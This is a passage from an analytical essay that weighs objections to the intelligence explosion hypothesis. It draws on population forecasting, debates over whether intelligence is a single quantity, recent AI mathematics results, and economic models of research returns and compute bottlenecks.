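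Von Foerster did not expect this to happen. According to Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026), the date marked the point at which the equation stopped giving a physically reasonable answer, and he meant it as a warning about unchecked growth. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula's forecasts were more accurate than many demographers' in the 1970s and 1980s, but that the population began to fall behind the curve in about 1993. By 2018 the formula predicted eight times the 1960 population, but the real population had not tripled. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

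Thorstad uses the story to show that even a long period of accelerating growth doesn't guarantee more of it. Population growth stopped accelerating because people had fewer children as they moved to cities and got more education, not because the world ran out of food or room. A forecaster who had looked only for physical limits would have missed this change.

This is one case about a different quantity, so it can't show that the growth of machine intelligence will flatten too. But both curves are hyperbolas, and nearly all of a hyperbola's growth comes at the very end, so the total growth depends heavily on when the curve fails. Von Foerster's formula failed about halfway between its publication and doomsday. If Bostrom's curve failed halfway, after nine months, the machine would be about 2.4 times as intelligent as at the start, compared with a thousand times if the curve held until the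 last few days.

### Which premise each objection denies

Most objections to the intelligence explosion fall into a few families, and each family bears on a different part of the argument.

| Objection | What it denies |
|---|---|
| There is no single quantity called intelligence | Thorstad's first component, the quantity |
| Machines cannot reach the human level | Chalmers's premise 1 |
| Humans are near the top of the scale, or nobody can extend the method that produced AI | Chalmers's premise 2 |
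| Each improvement is harder to find than the last, or one slow input holds up the rest | The proportionality thesis, and so premise 3 |
| Machines get better at designing machines but not at much else | The break in human history |
| War, shortage, a ban or lack of interest stops the work | No premise, because these are defeaters |

The last row implies that if every government banned the research and the ban held, there would be no superintelligence, but Chalmers's conclusion would still be correct as he worded it. Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents an explosion, it will most likely be a decision not to go ahead. Someone can therefore accept all three premises and still expect no explosion.

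Critics have often disputed the earlier premises. A journal published 26 responses to Chalmers's article, and he counted about seven of their authors as thoroughly sceptical. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers found that four of them had expressed doubts without really engaging his arguments. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his case might depend largely on it. Thorstad's paper does concentrate on growth, so it is more useful here than a general expression of disbelief.

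### Disproof, lack of support and lower odds

"Refute" can mean at least three things. A critic might prove that the conclusion is false, show that the premises give no good reason to believe it, or show that an intelligence explosion is less likely or further off than the argument's supporters think.

Proving the conclusion false requires showing that there is a limit machines cannot get past. In his response to Chalmers, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a higher computational class, one that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve, and that superintelligence is therefore out of reach. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so there is plenty of room for superintelligence inside it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that a series of improvements, each much smaller than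 the one before, approaches a limit. The mathematics is right, but it shows only that the conclusion could be false. To prove it false, McDermott would also have had to show that the improvements really do shrink like that and that the limit lies well short of superintelligence.

Thorstad's replies about Turing and Moore's Law show that the evidence Chalmers and Bostrom offered does not support their claim of rapid, sustained growth, but someone else could still supply better evidence.

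The AI researcher Igor Aleksander raised an objection of the remaining kind when he argued that existing AI was far from the human level. Chalmers replied that this might cast doubt on human-level AI within years or decades, but not within centuries. Both could be right, because a long delay would refute Vinge's date but not Chalmers's conclusion.

Measurements of AI progress can also raise or lower the odds of an intelligence explosion, but they can't settle the question by themselves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that whether growth heads for infinity depends on the whole future course of the curve, and researchers can only measure its past. Growth that is slow now could speed up later, or the reverse. The paper still treats rising returns as evidence for an explosion and falling returns as evidence against one. It also notes that AI could have large effects without an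 explosion. If machines made AI research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, the field would make a decade of progress every year.

### Who has to prove what

Thorstad's first argument against the hypothesis is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. He thinks it is not enough to show that very fast growth is physically possible or that a few considerations suggest it.

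As a rule about probability this is sound. If a claim starts at 1%, evidence that is ten times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false raises it to about 9%, and reaching even odds takes evidence that is a hundred times as likely. The dispute is about the starting figure. Thorstad can point to population and many other quantities that grew quickly for a time and then levelled off, and a low figure seems fair for Bostrom's thousandfold rise in intelligence in 18 months. But Chalmers's claim of a hundredfold rise within decades is weaker. It holds in every future where Bostrom's does and in some slower ones too, so it must be at least as probable, and is surely a good deal more so.

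Thorstad also states his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. Early in the paper he writes that the "falsity" of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. Later he concludes that it would be inappropriate "at this time" to place substantial confidence in it. The abstract of the working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), calls the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". His arguments justify the later wording. Discrediting the examples of Turing and Moore's Law, like discrediting a forecaster, only returns the claim to the probability it had before that evidence was offered. Bringing the probability close to zero requires evidence against the claim, such as proof that the gains from each round of improvement shrink too fast to sustain an explosion. Thorstad does offer general reasons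 to expect growth to slow, including falling research productivity, but he says they do not make the hypothesis physically impossible.

So anyone who wants to raise or lower the probability bears the burden of proof. Chalmers accepts something close to this when he asks opponents to say exactly where the argument fails and supporters to show that no obstacle will stop it. Supporters sometimes overlook their part. In IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel take a list of possible bottlenecks drawn up by the researcher Anders Sandberg, argue that none is likely to be a significant issue, and conclude that an explosion is "a very likely outcome". Even if they are right about every item, they have only ruled out the obstacles on Sandberg's list. Similarly, the demographers of 1960 could have ruled out famine, war and plague, and von Foerster's curve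 would still have failed.

Estimating the returns to research directly is a better way to take on the burden of proof. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* does this by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows.

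## Whether intelligence is one quantity, and whether machines can reach the human level

Economists need a number for how good AI software is to compare its rate of improvement with the effort that goes into it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) denies that intelligence has such a number. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because he thinks intelligence consists of separate abilities, not a single scale on which machines will overtake people. One of his examples is the squirrel, which can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns. No person can do that, but few would conclude that squirrels are more intelligent than people.

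If Kelly is right, there is no quantity to put on the vertical axis of Chalmers's and Bostrom's growth curves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless intelligences can be ranked in a single order. Scoring every kind of task and adding up the scores would produce a ranking, but it would depend on how much each task counts. Suppose a person scores 100 at both mathematics and handling objects, and a machine scores 200 and 20. The machine averages 110 and is ahead if the two tasks count equally, but it gets 92 and is behind if handling objects counts for 60% of the total, and neither weighting is more correct than the other.

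Kelly also thinks that a mind can't be good at everything, because engineers always have to trade one quality against another. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defended a similar view in The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch*, first published in 2017. He argued that no organism could beat every species in its own habitat, since it would have to withstand heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. A reader replied that such trade-offs only apply to a design that has reached its limits. Humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and may still be far from the limit.

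Hoel later conceded that single AI systems could now do many tasks very well, and he expected human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thought true superintelligence impossible. But an intelligence explosion doesn't need one machine that is best at everything, because a team of specialised machines could do the research together, as human specialists do.

### How AI systems' abilities vary together

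Researchers can measure whether different abilities go together in AI systems. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 versions of leading AI models scored on the same twelve tests, which covered areas such as academic knowledge, coding and simulated office work. A single weighted total of the twelve scores accounted for 79% of the differences between the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models and ten tests. In people, the corresponding share is usually between 40% and 60%, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. So the abilities of AI models are more closely correlated than those of people, at least on the tests that developers use.

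Part of this is because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%. The pattern may also be weakening. On a set of four tests, Krakauer found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. The second figure is only weak evidence because it comes from four models.

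These studies count against Kelly's claim that there is no single thing to measure, but not against Chilson and Schwitzgebel's arguments, because a correlation shows whether scores rise together, not how high they are. If three models scored 30, 60 and 90 at mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 at surgery, the correlation would be perfect, but even the best model would be bad at surgery.

Kelly had a stronger point in 2017 when he wrote that he could find no evidence of AI performance doubling at regular intervals. The evaluation organisation METR has since measured such doublings, however, in the length of the software tasks that AI can complete.

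### An explosion of something other than intelligence

Chalmers had seen this objection coming and rewrote his argument so that it doesn't mention intelligence. He needs only two abilities, which he calls G and H. G is an ability that helps its owner to build systems with more G, such as skill at programming. H is something people care about, such as skill at scientific reasoning. His argument then has three conditions:

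- People can build a machine with more G than they have themselves.
- The proportionality thesis holds for G instead of for intelligence.
- Large enough gains in G bring some gain in H.

If all three conditions hold and nothing stops the work, G explodes and H increases with it, whether or not either should be called "intelligence".

This is a good reply to Kelly, but his objection still applies to the third condition. Suppose H improves by 10% every time G doubles. After ten doublings, the machines would be about a thousand times better at programming but only 2.6 times better at science. Chalmers admits that it is an open question how closely such abilities go together. He adds that the programming machine needn't have the other ability itself, as long as it can build a machine that does.

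In 2026 the same issue appears as a distinction between narrow skill at AI research and broad ability, and some economists now build this distinction into their models. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects "human-level" generality as a goal and proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks, in order to move researchers away from the idea of general intelligence. But learning speed might itself be a candidate for G, if systems that learn quickly turn out to be good at building systems that learn even faster.

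Chalmers also concedes that for any scale on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. If four successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16, the score doubles at every step. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. The shape of a growth curve therefore depends on the scale, and a forecast of "a thousand times human intelligence" has no clear meaning until someone defines the scale. Kelly's objection weakens that kind of forecast. It doesn't affect a forecast that machines will do ten years' worth of today's AI research in one year, which is clear because its unit is time.

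### Chollet's octopus

François Chollet, who created a popular software library for building neural networks, argued in "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017) that intelligence exists only in relation to a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and pointed out that children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

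Chollet relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, two of the eight possible sequences of three coin flips begin with two heads, and one of those ends in heads and the other in tails. If all eight sequences are equally likely, seeing two heads does not help predict the third flip.

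Yudkowsky replied that the real world isn't like this, because it has patterns. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability of heads after M heads and N tails:

Probability of heads = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a 67% chance of heads on the next flip, and after a thousand heads in a row it gives 99.9%. It learns the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. A person is more general still. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule learns only that a third of them are heads, but a person soon predicts every flip.

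So one mind can be more general than another in our world, even if neither is better in every conceivable world. But Yudkowsky's examples can be ranked because each predictor can do nearly everything that the one before it can. People and squirrels can't be ranked this way, and neither can people and today's AI. This may not matter much for an intelligence explosion, because the machine only has to beat human researchers at the tasks that make up AI research.

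Chollet's second argument was that if the brain were what limits problem-solving, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances and would "solve major outstanding problems", which in his view they don't. Yudkowsky answered that the cleverest people still have ordinary human brains, not brains a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket either, but that isn't evidence about whether humans can. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that played the board game Go against itself for three days, without studying any human games, and ended up far better than any human player. Human geniuses therefore don't mark the limit of what is possible in Go, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the result is weak evidence about science.

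Three of the critics who replied to Chalmers had raised similar worries about understanding, embodiment and culture. Chalmers answered that if a body and a culture are essential, engineers can give a machine both. To some extent they already have. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so Chollet's comparison with a child raised by wolves doesn't fit it, though this supports his broader claim that much of our intelligence lies outside our heads. Chollet could still say that a machine needs new experience to go beyond what people have already written. Yudkowsky accepts that it needs some, but the theorem doesn't establish whether that means three days or three decades.

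### Dreyfus and the unwritten rules

Hubert Dreyfus doubted that the AI of his time would get near the human level, which would block the argument at Chalmers's first premise. His *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), which Fehlinger quoted under Carrico's reply to Tarleton, traces the problem to Plato. According to Dreyfus, Plato held that cooks and poets have no real knowledge because they can't state what they do as explicit rules. AI pioneers such as Marvin Minsky adopted this view of knowledge and tried to give computers common sense as facts and rules.

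Dreyfus thought that writing down all of common sense as facts and rules was "a hopeless task", for two main reasons. First, facts depend on other facts without end. To recognise a chair, someone has to know how it relates to the shape of the human body, to getting tired, and to the custom of having furniture, and each of these makes sense only as part of a whole way of life. Second, a program needs further rules to determine when its first rules are relevant, and then more rules for those. He thought people escape this regress because their common sense is mostly know-how, like a cook's sense of taste, rather than a list of beliefs.

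Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules. Programs that relied on them did well in small, tidy domains but did not extend to larger ones. The systems that replaced them learn from examples, so nobody has to write out a definition of a chair. When developers train a neural network, an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it until its answers fit the examples.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had come close to this idea. They suggested that the brain might recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one without first listing its features, and then repeat what had worked before. They proposed a kind of hologram as the mechanism, but Dreyfus later admitted that this was unconvincing because nobody had found anything like holograms in the brain. Neural networks provide a better mechanism. His critique of rules therefore gives no reason to expect learned systems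 to fail, and it helps explain why they did better than rule-based ones.

He also held that human know-how depends on having interests, feelings and a body, and he may have been partly right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still list manual dexterity and reliably interpreting everyday scenes among the tasks that are effortless for people but hard for AI.

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system that no mathematics can model adequately, and that computers can run only what mathematics can model. Arkady Plotnitsky, a critic from cultural studies, had earlier raised complexity as an objection to Chalmers. Chalmers answered with a generous timetable, which he admitted was guesswork. He allowed until the end of this century to simulate brain cells and their connections, another century for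 whatever structure remained, and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument also has a gap that doesn't depend on any timetable. Even if nobody can ever model a brain, a machine might get the same results in another way, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, as Kelly himself points out. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every other way fails too, which is hard to argue now that machines that aren't copies of a brain write fluent prose and prove theorems.

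### The 2007 checklist

In September 2007, "Utilitarian" gave Carrico's side a list of six developments, which he didn't mean as a definition of human-level AI. Fehlinger called only the first four "pretty interesting". He said nothing about the fifth, the mouse, and took the last as a sign that "Utilitarian" might be out of touch with reality. "Utilitarian" explained that he had included the last item to show the danger of waiting for that much agreement.

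| Item on the list | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Translating better than 90% of human translators | Probably met for everyday text in widely used languages |
| Recognising objects better than people | Met on standard photograph tests, but not in every real scene |
| Proving major open problems in mathematics, in a form people can understand | Met |
| Planning and carrying out all of a patient's treatment, including surgery | Not met |
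| Simulating a mouse's brain so well that it can run a mouse's body normally | Not met |
| A theory of intelligence, built into a learning system, that most computer scientists expect to match humans in every field within five years | Not met |

The clearest result is in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding approximate answers even slightly better than those from standard methods is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, followed in November.

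On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the paper is five pages long, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Specialists can read a proof that short for themselves. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists complained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving famous problems is only a stand-in for the real aim of understanding. Their worry about the future of mathematics is serious, but they accepted that AI can now solve major problems.

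These proofs weaken Chollet's argument from geniuses. He expected an AI with a superhuman brain to achieve little more than a clever person, and cited as evidence how few people solve major outstanding problems. Machines have now solved several such problems. The proofs also extend Yudkowsky's case well beyond Go, because a mathematician may have to invent new objects and not just choose among legal moves. But in mathematics, as in Go, a computer can check results quickly if the proof is formal, so a machine can make a million harmless mistakes and learn from them. Much of programming is like this too, but surgery isn't, which may be why AI met the programming item and not the surgery one.

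Copying a mouse brain would test brain emulation, a route the leading developers didn't take, so the failure to do it is weak evidence about what their machines can do. The lack of a theory of intelligence is more informative. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had argued that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds, and a complete psychology, before they could design anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers replied that machine learning might take a quite different route. He was right at least about mathematics. Researchers still disagree about what intelligence is, but they have built systems that solve problems on which generations of mathematicians had failed.

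AI matched mathematicians before it matched mice, the reverse of what we would expect if intelligence were a single scale running from mice up to Einstein. That order fits Kelly's account of intelligence, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, better than it fits a single scale. It also means that machines can't yet be said to have reached the human level in the broad sense that Chalmers's first premise requires. They fall short even on work done at a computer. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude Fable 5.2 does at least as well as a human professional on only about two in five paid freelance projects.

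But this unevenness helps sceptics less than Kelly might have hoped. Mathematics and programming are among the abilities that AI research uses most, so machines are becoming superhuman at roughly the abilities that Chalmers's revised argument requires. To stop that argument at the human level, a critic now has to name an ability that machines lack and AI research requires. Poor manual dexterity, for example, might slow the building of chip factories but not the writing of software.

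## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks in research

Even if machines have every ability AI research requires, an intelligence explosion need not follow, because research may get harder faster than the machines get better at it. This is the strongest objection to Good's inference. It applies even if the ultraintelligent machine exists and is as skilled at design as he supposed, and it is based on decades of measurements from other fields.

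Those measurements are of research productivity, the amount of progress per unit of research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured it for various industries, products and firms and found it falling everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. The pace held from 1971 to 2014, but maintaining it in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, quotes their estimate that research productivity in semiconductors was falling by 7% a year.

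Agricultural research shows a similar decline in returns. According to figures that Thorstad cites, developed countries raised their spending on it by more than 60% after inflation between 1971 and 1991, but the growth of crop yields per acre fell by 15%. A dollar of research therefore bought a little over half as much growth as before. Medical research also produces far fewer new drugs per dollar than it used to.

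Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish go first, and the rest are harder to catch. He argues that the difficulty lies in the remaining problems rather than in the researchers, so replacing humans with machines won't bring back the easy discoveries. He makes an exception for the part of the decline in returns that comes from the growing body of knowledge each researcher has to master, because machines are good at mastering it.

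Unlike better wheat, better AI systems can do the research that improves them, so each advance also adds research capacity. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether this capacity grows faster than further advances become harder to find.

### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones put both effects into one equation. Applied to AI software, it reads:

New progress = effort^λ × level^(1−β)

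"Level" is how good the software already is, for instance how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. "Effort" is the amount of research going on. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make only about 1.6 times as much progress, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed team adds the same amount every year, so its percentage growth halves each time the level doubles.

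Now let AI do the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort rises in proportion to the level. In units that make the two equal, we can replace effort with level:

New progress = level^λ × level^(1−β) = level^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by the level gives the growth rate:

Growth rate = level^(λ−β)

The growth rate therefore rises with the level only if λ exceeds β. Each doubling of the level multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table compares a fixed human team with two cases in which AI supplies the effort. In all three cases, β is 1 and the first doubling takes one year.

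| | Fixed team | AI effort, λ = 0.7 | AI effort, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 2 years | 1.23 years | 0.87 years |
| Tenth doubling | 512 years | 6.5 years | 0.29 years |
| First ten doublings together | 1,023 years | 30 years | 5.8 years |
| All doublings | never finished | never finished | 7.7 years |

A λ of 1.2 means that researchers help one another more than they hinder one another. Many economists rule out values above 1, but λ = 0.8 with β = 0.6 would give the same doubling times, because these depend only on the difference between λ and β.

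Both AI cases are feedback loops, but only one explodes. With λ at 0.7, feedback still shortens the tenth doubling from 512 years to 6.5. Machines go on designing better machines for ever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. This refutes Good's claim that machines designing better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

The equation still allows an explosion, but it makes the outcome depend on two numbers, λ and β, whereas Good thought an explosion was certain. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is roughly the claim that λ is at least as large as β.

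Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research productivity in semiconductors halved only a little more than four times. If λ is 1, that makes β about 0.2. If the chips themselves had done the research, in proportion to their density, progress would have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting harder to find. However, Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort includes equipment as well as people, so the returns to labour alone would be lower.

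The same figures weaken one of Thorstad's replies to Bostrom. The effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold, but the last doubling added about a million times as much density as the first. Recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for the effort each further unit requires, therefore fell when measured per transistor. Thorstad's case against Bostrom then depends on the other reply, that twice as many transistors don't make a machine twice as intelligent.

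Thorstad supports that reply with evidence from chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The choice of scale matters here too, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds.

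Jones's equation avoids this problem by measuring efficiency instead of intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the equation therefore really describes a "labour explosion", a rapid growth in the number of AI researchers. The paper treats this as a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Adding up the loops

Real AI research has more than one feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and these systems then find further algorithms. Existing algorithms can also help or hinder the search for new ones directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a general rule for combining such loops. It uses elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Multiply the elasticities along each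 loop, add the loops together and compare the total with one:

- Below one, growth slows and fizzles out.
- At exactly one, growth is exponential.
- Above one, growth speeds up even if the supply of people and chips stays fixed. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

Suppose that algorithms 1% better make AI systems 0.8% more capable, and that systems 1% more capable speed up the discovery of algorithms by 0.9%. The strength of this loop is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If better algorithms also speed up discovery directly, with an elasticity of 0.2, the total is 0.92 and growth fizzles out. If the 0.9 rises to 1.1, the total becomes 1.08. A modest improvement in AI's usefulness as a researcher can therefore make growth accelerate instead. In Jones's equation, which is a special case, the direct loop has a strength of 1 − β and the loop through AI labour a strength of λ, so the total exceeds one exactly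 when λ exceeds β.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the total still below one, but rising. They also stress that elasticities can change as AI improves, so even if the total rises above one, it may not stay there.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) extends the idea to several companies that learn from each other. For example, with two similar laboratories, each gain at one might lead to 0.7 times as much further gain there and 0.4 times as much at the other, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. Neither would take off alone, because each gain would lead to a smaller one, but together they could, because each gain would lead to 1.1 times as much further gain across the two. A measurement from a single company could therefore miss an acceleration in the industry.

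### How large the returns to software research are

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, without knowing either exponent. When software improves at a steady rate, growing research effort must exactly offset growing difficulty, so the ratio equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this comparison and gives a range of 1 to 4 for the returns. A value above one means that progress would accelerate once AI did all the research, provided that nothing else limited it.

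In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) makes such an estimate and collects earlier ones by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues. By his figures, the efficiency of AI models on fixed tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so the returns are only just above one.

| Estimate | Kind of software | Returns | Range |
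|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | AI models on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but only one range in the table excludes values below one. Erdil and colleagues' work on several kinds of software has also been interpreted in different ways. *GATE* (2025), which describes a model of AI automation, uses returns of about 1.25 based on this work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes from it only that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth and that the evidence is inconclusive.

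Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work out what Ho and Whitfill's numbers would imply in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's many authors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper uses average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

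Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates could be too high or too low. The main reason to think they are too high is that computing power grew rapidly during the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. If half of the measured progress in language models came from bigger computers, the estimate of 1.89 would drop to about 0.95 and would no longer imply an explosion. The existing estimates also mostly measure how much computing power developers need to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on how much they need to run one.

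On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, including better tools for the model to use. The number of researchers is also often estimated crudely, for example by counting the people who have published papers in a field. If that count misses neighbouring fields that were growing faster or slower, the ratio will be wrong.

### Why a scarce input can end an acceleration

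So far we have treated AI labour as the only input to research. Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and during a software explosion they would have to use roughly the chips that already exist.

How much this matters depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. Inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, as gas can replace electricity for heating a house. They are complements if they have to go together. Someone with two wheels and a thousand bicycle frames can build only one bicycle.

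Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is above one for substitutes and below one for complements. Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally, and that a laboratory gets 100 times as much labour but no more chips. With an elasticity of 2, the standard formula gives about 30 times as much effective research. With an elasticity of 0.5, it gives 1.98 times as much, and even infinitely many AI researchers could not more than double the original amount.

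In the second case, effort in Jones's equation stops rising while ideas keep getting harder to find. The laboratory is then in the same position as the fixed team, whatever the value of λ. Under the loop rule, the elasticity of research to AI capability falls towards zero, and so does the elasticity of the whole loop.

The same arithmetic applies to tasks that AI can't do. In an example Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, if all but the slowest tenth of an algorithm can be sped up without limit, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. The limit is less severe if other tasks can partly make up for the slow ones. In Tadepalli's model, which uses an elasticity of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on nine-tenths of all research tasks would raise research output about 370-fold. If AI could do 99% of the tasks, the maximum increase would be more than 100,000-fold.

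Tasks that only humans can do therefore need not stop an acceleration, as long as their number shrinks fast enough. But automating tasks quickly isn't sufficient either, because if AI systems learn to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to be divided among more tasks. Tadepalli concludes that an explosion requires fast progress in both automation and efficiency. He ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. When only one condition failed, it was usually efficiency. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since the data are too poor to give one.

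### Can researchers replace computing power?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the fullest attempt to measure whether labour and computing power are substitutes. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, Whitfill and Wu estimated the number of employees, their average pay, the rental price of computing power and the amount used for research.

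Their method relies on changes in relative prices. If companies use far more computing power per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to staff, the two are substitutes, whereas if the mix hardly changes, they are complements. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. On this estimate, AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips, and a software explosion would remain possible.

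Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, which take more computing power every year. When they counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could set one off without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

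The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, but the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive. Companies moved their spending towards computing power. If computing power is what they were buying, they appear to have readily used it as a cheaper substitute for staff. But if they were buying large experiments, they appear to have spent more because they needed those experiments even at a higher price.

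Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The method uses only changes, so a wrong fraction would do no harm if the true one stayed constant. But a constant fraction also means that the number of large experiments never changed, and that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship the second estimate is supposed to measure. The first estimate is doubtful because taking the size of the largest models into account changed the result enormously, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right input. So the compute bottleneck remains a serious possibility that nobody has confirmed or ruled out.

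### Other inputs that could run short

*Training compute.* Developers need chips for training new models as well as for experiments. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved faster at large scale than at small. Cunningham and colleagues put the rates at about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. So many improvements have their full effect only when developers train with more computing power.

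To show how this could affect an intelligence explosion, Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If training compute is 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers could then produce much better algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

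But the pattern may reflect developers' incentives. They expected ever larger computers, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of small ones. Researchers, human or artificial, would have a strong reason to look for such algorithms if their supply of chips were fixed.

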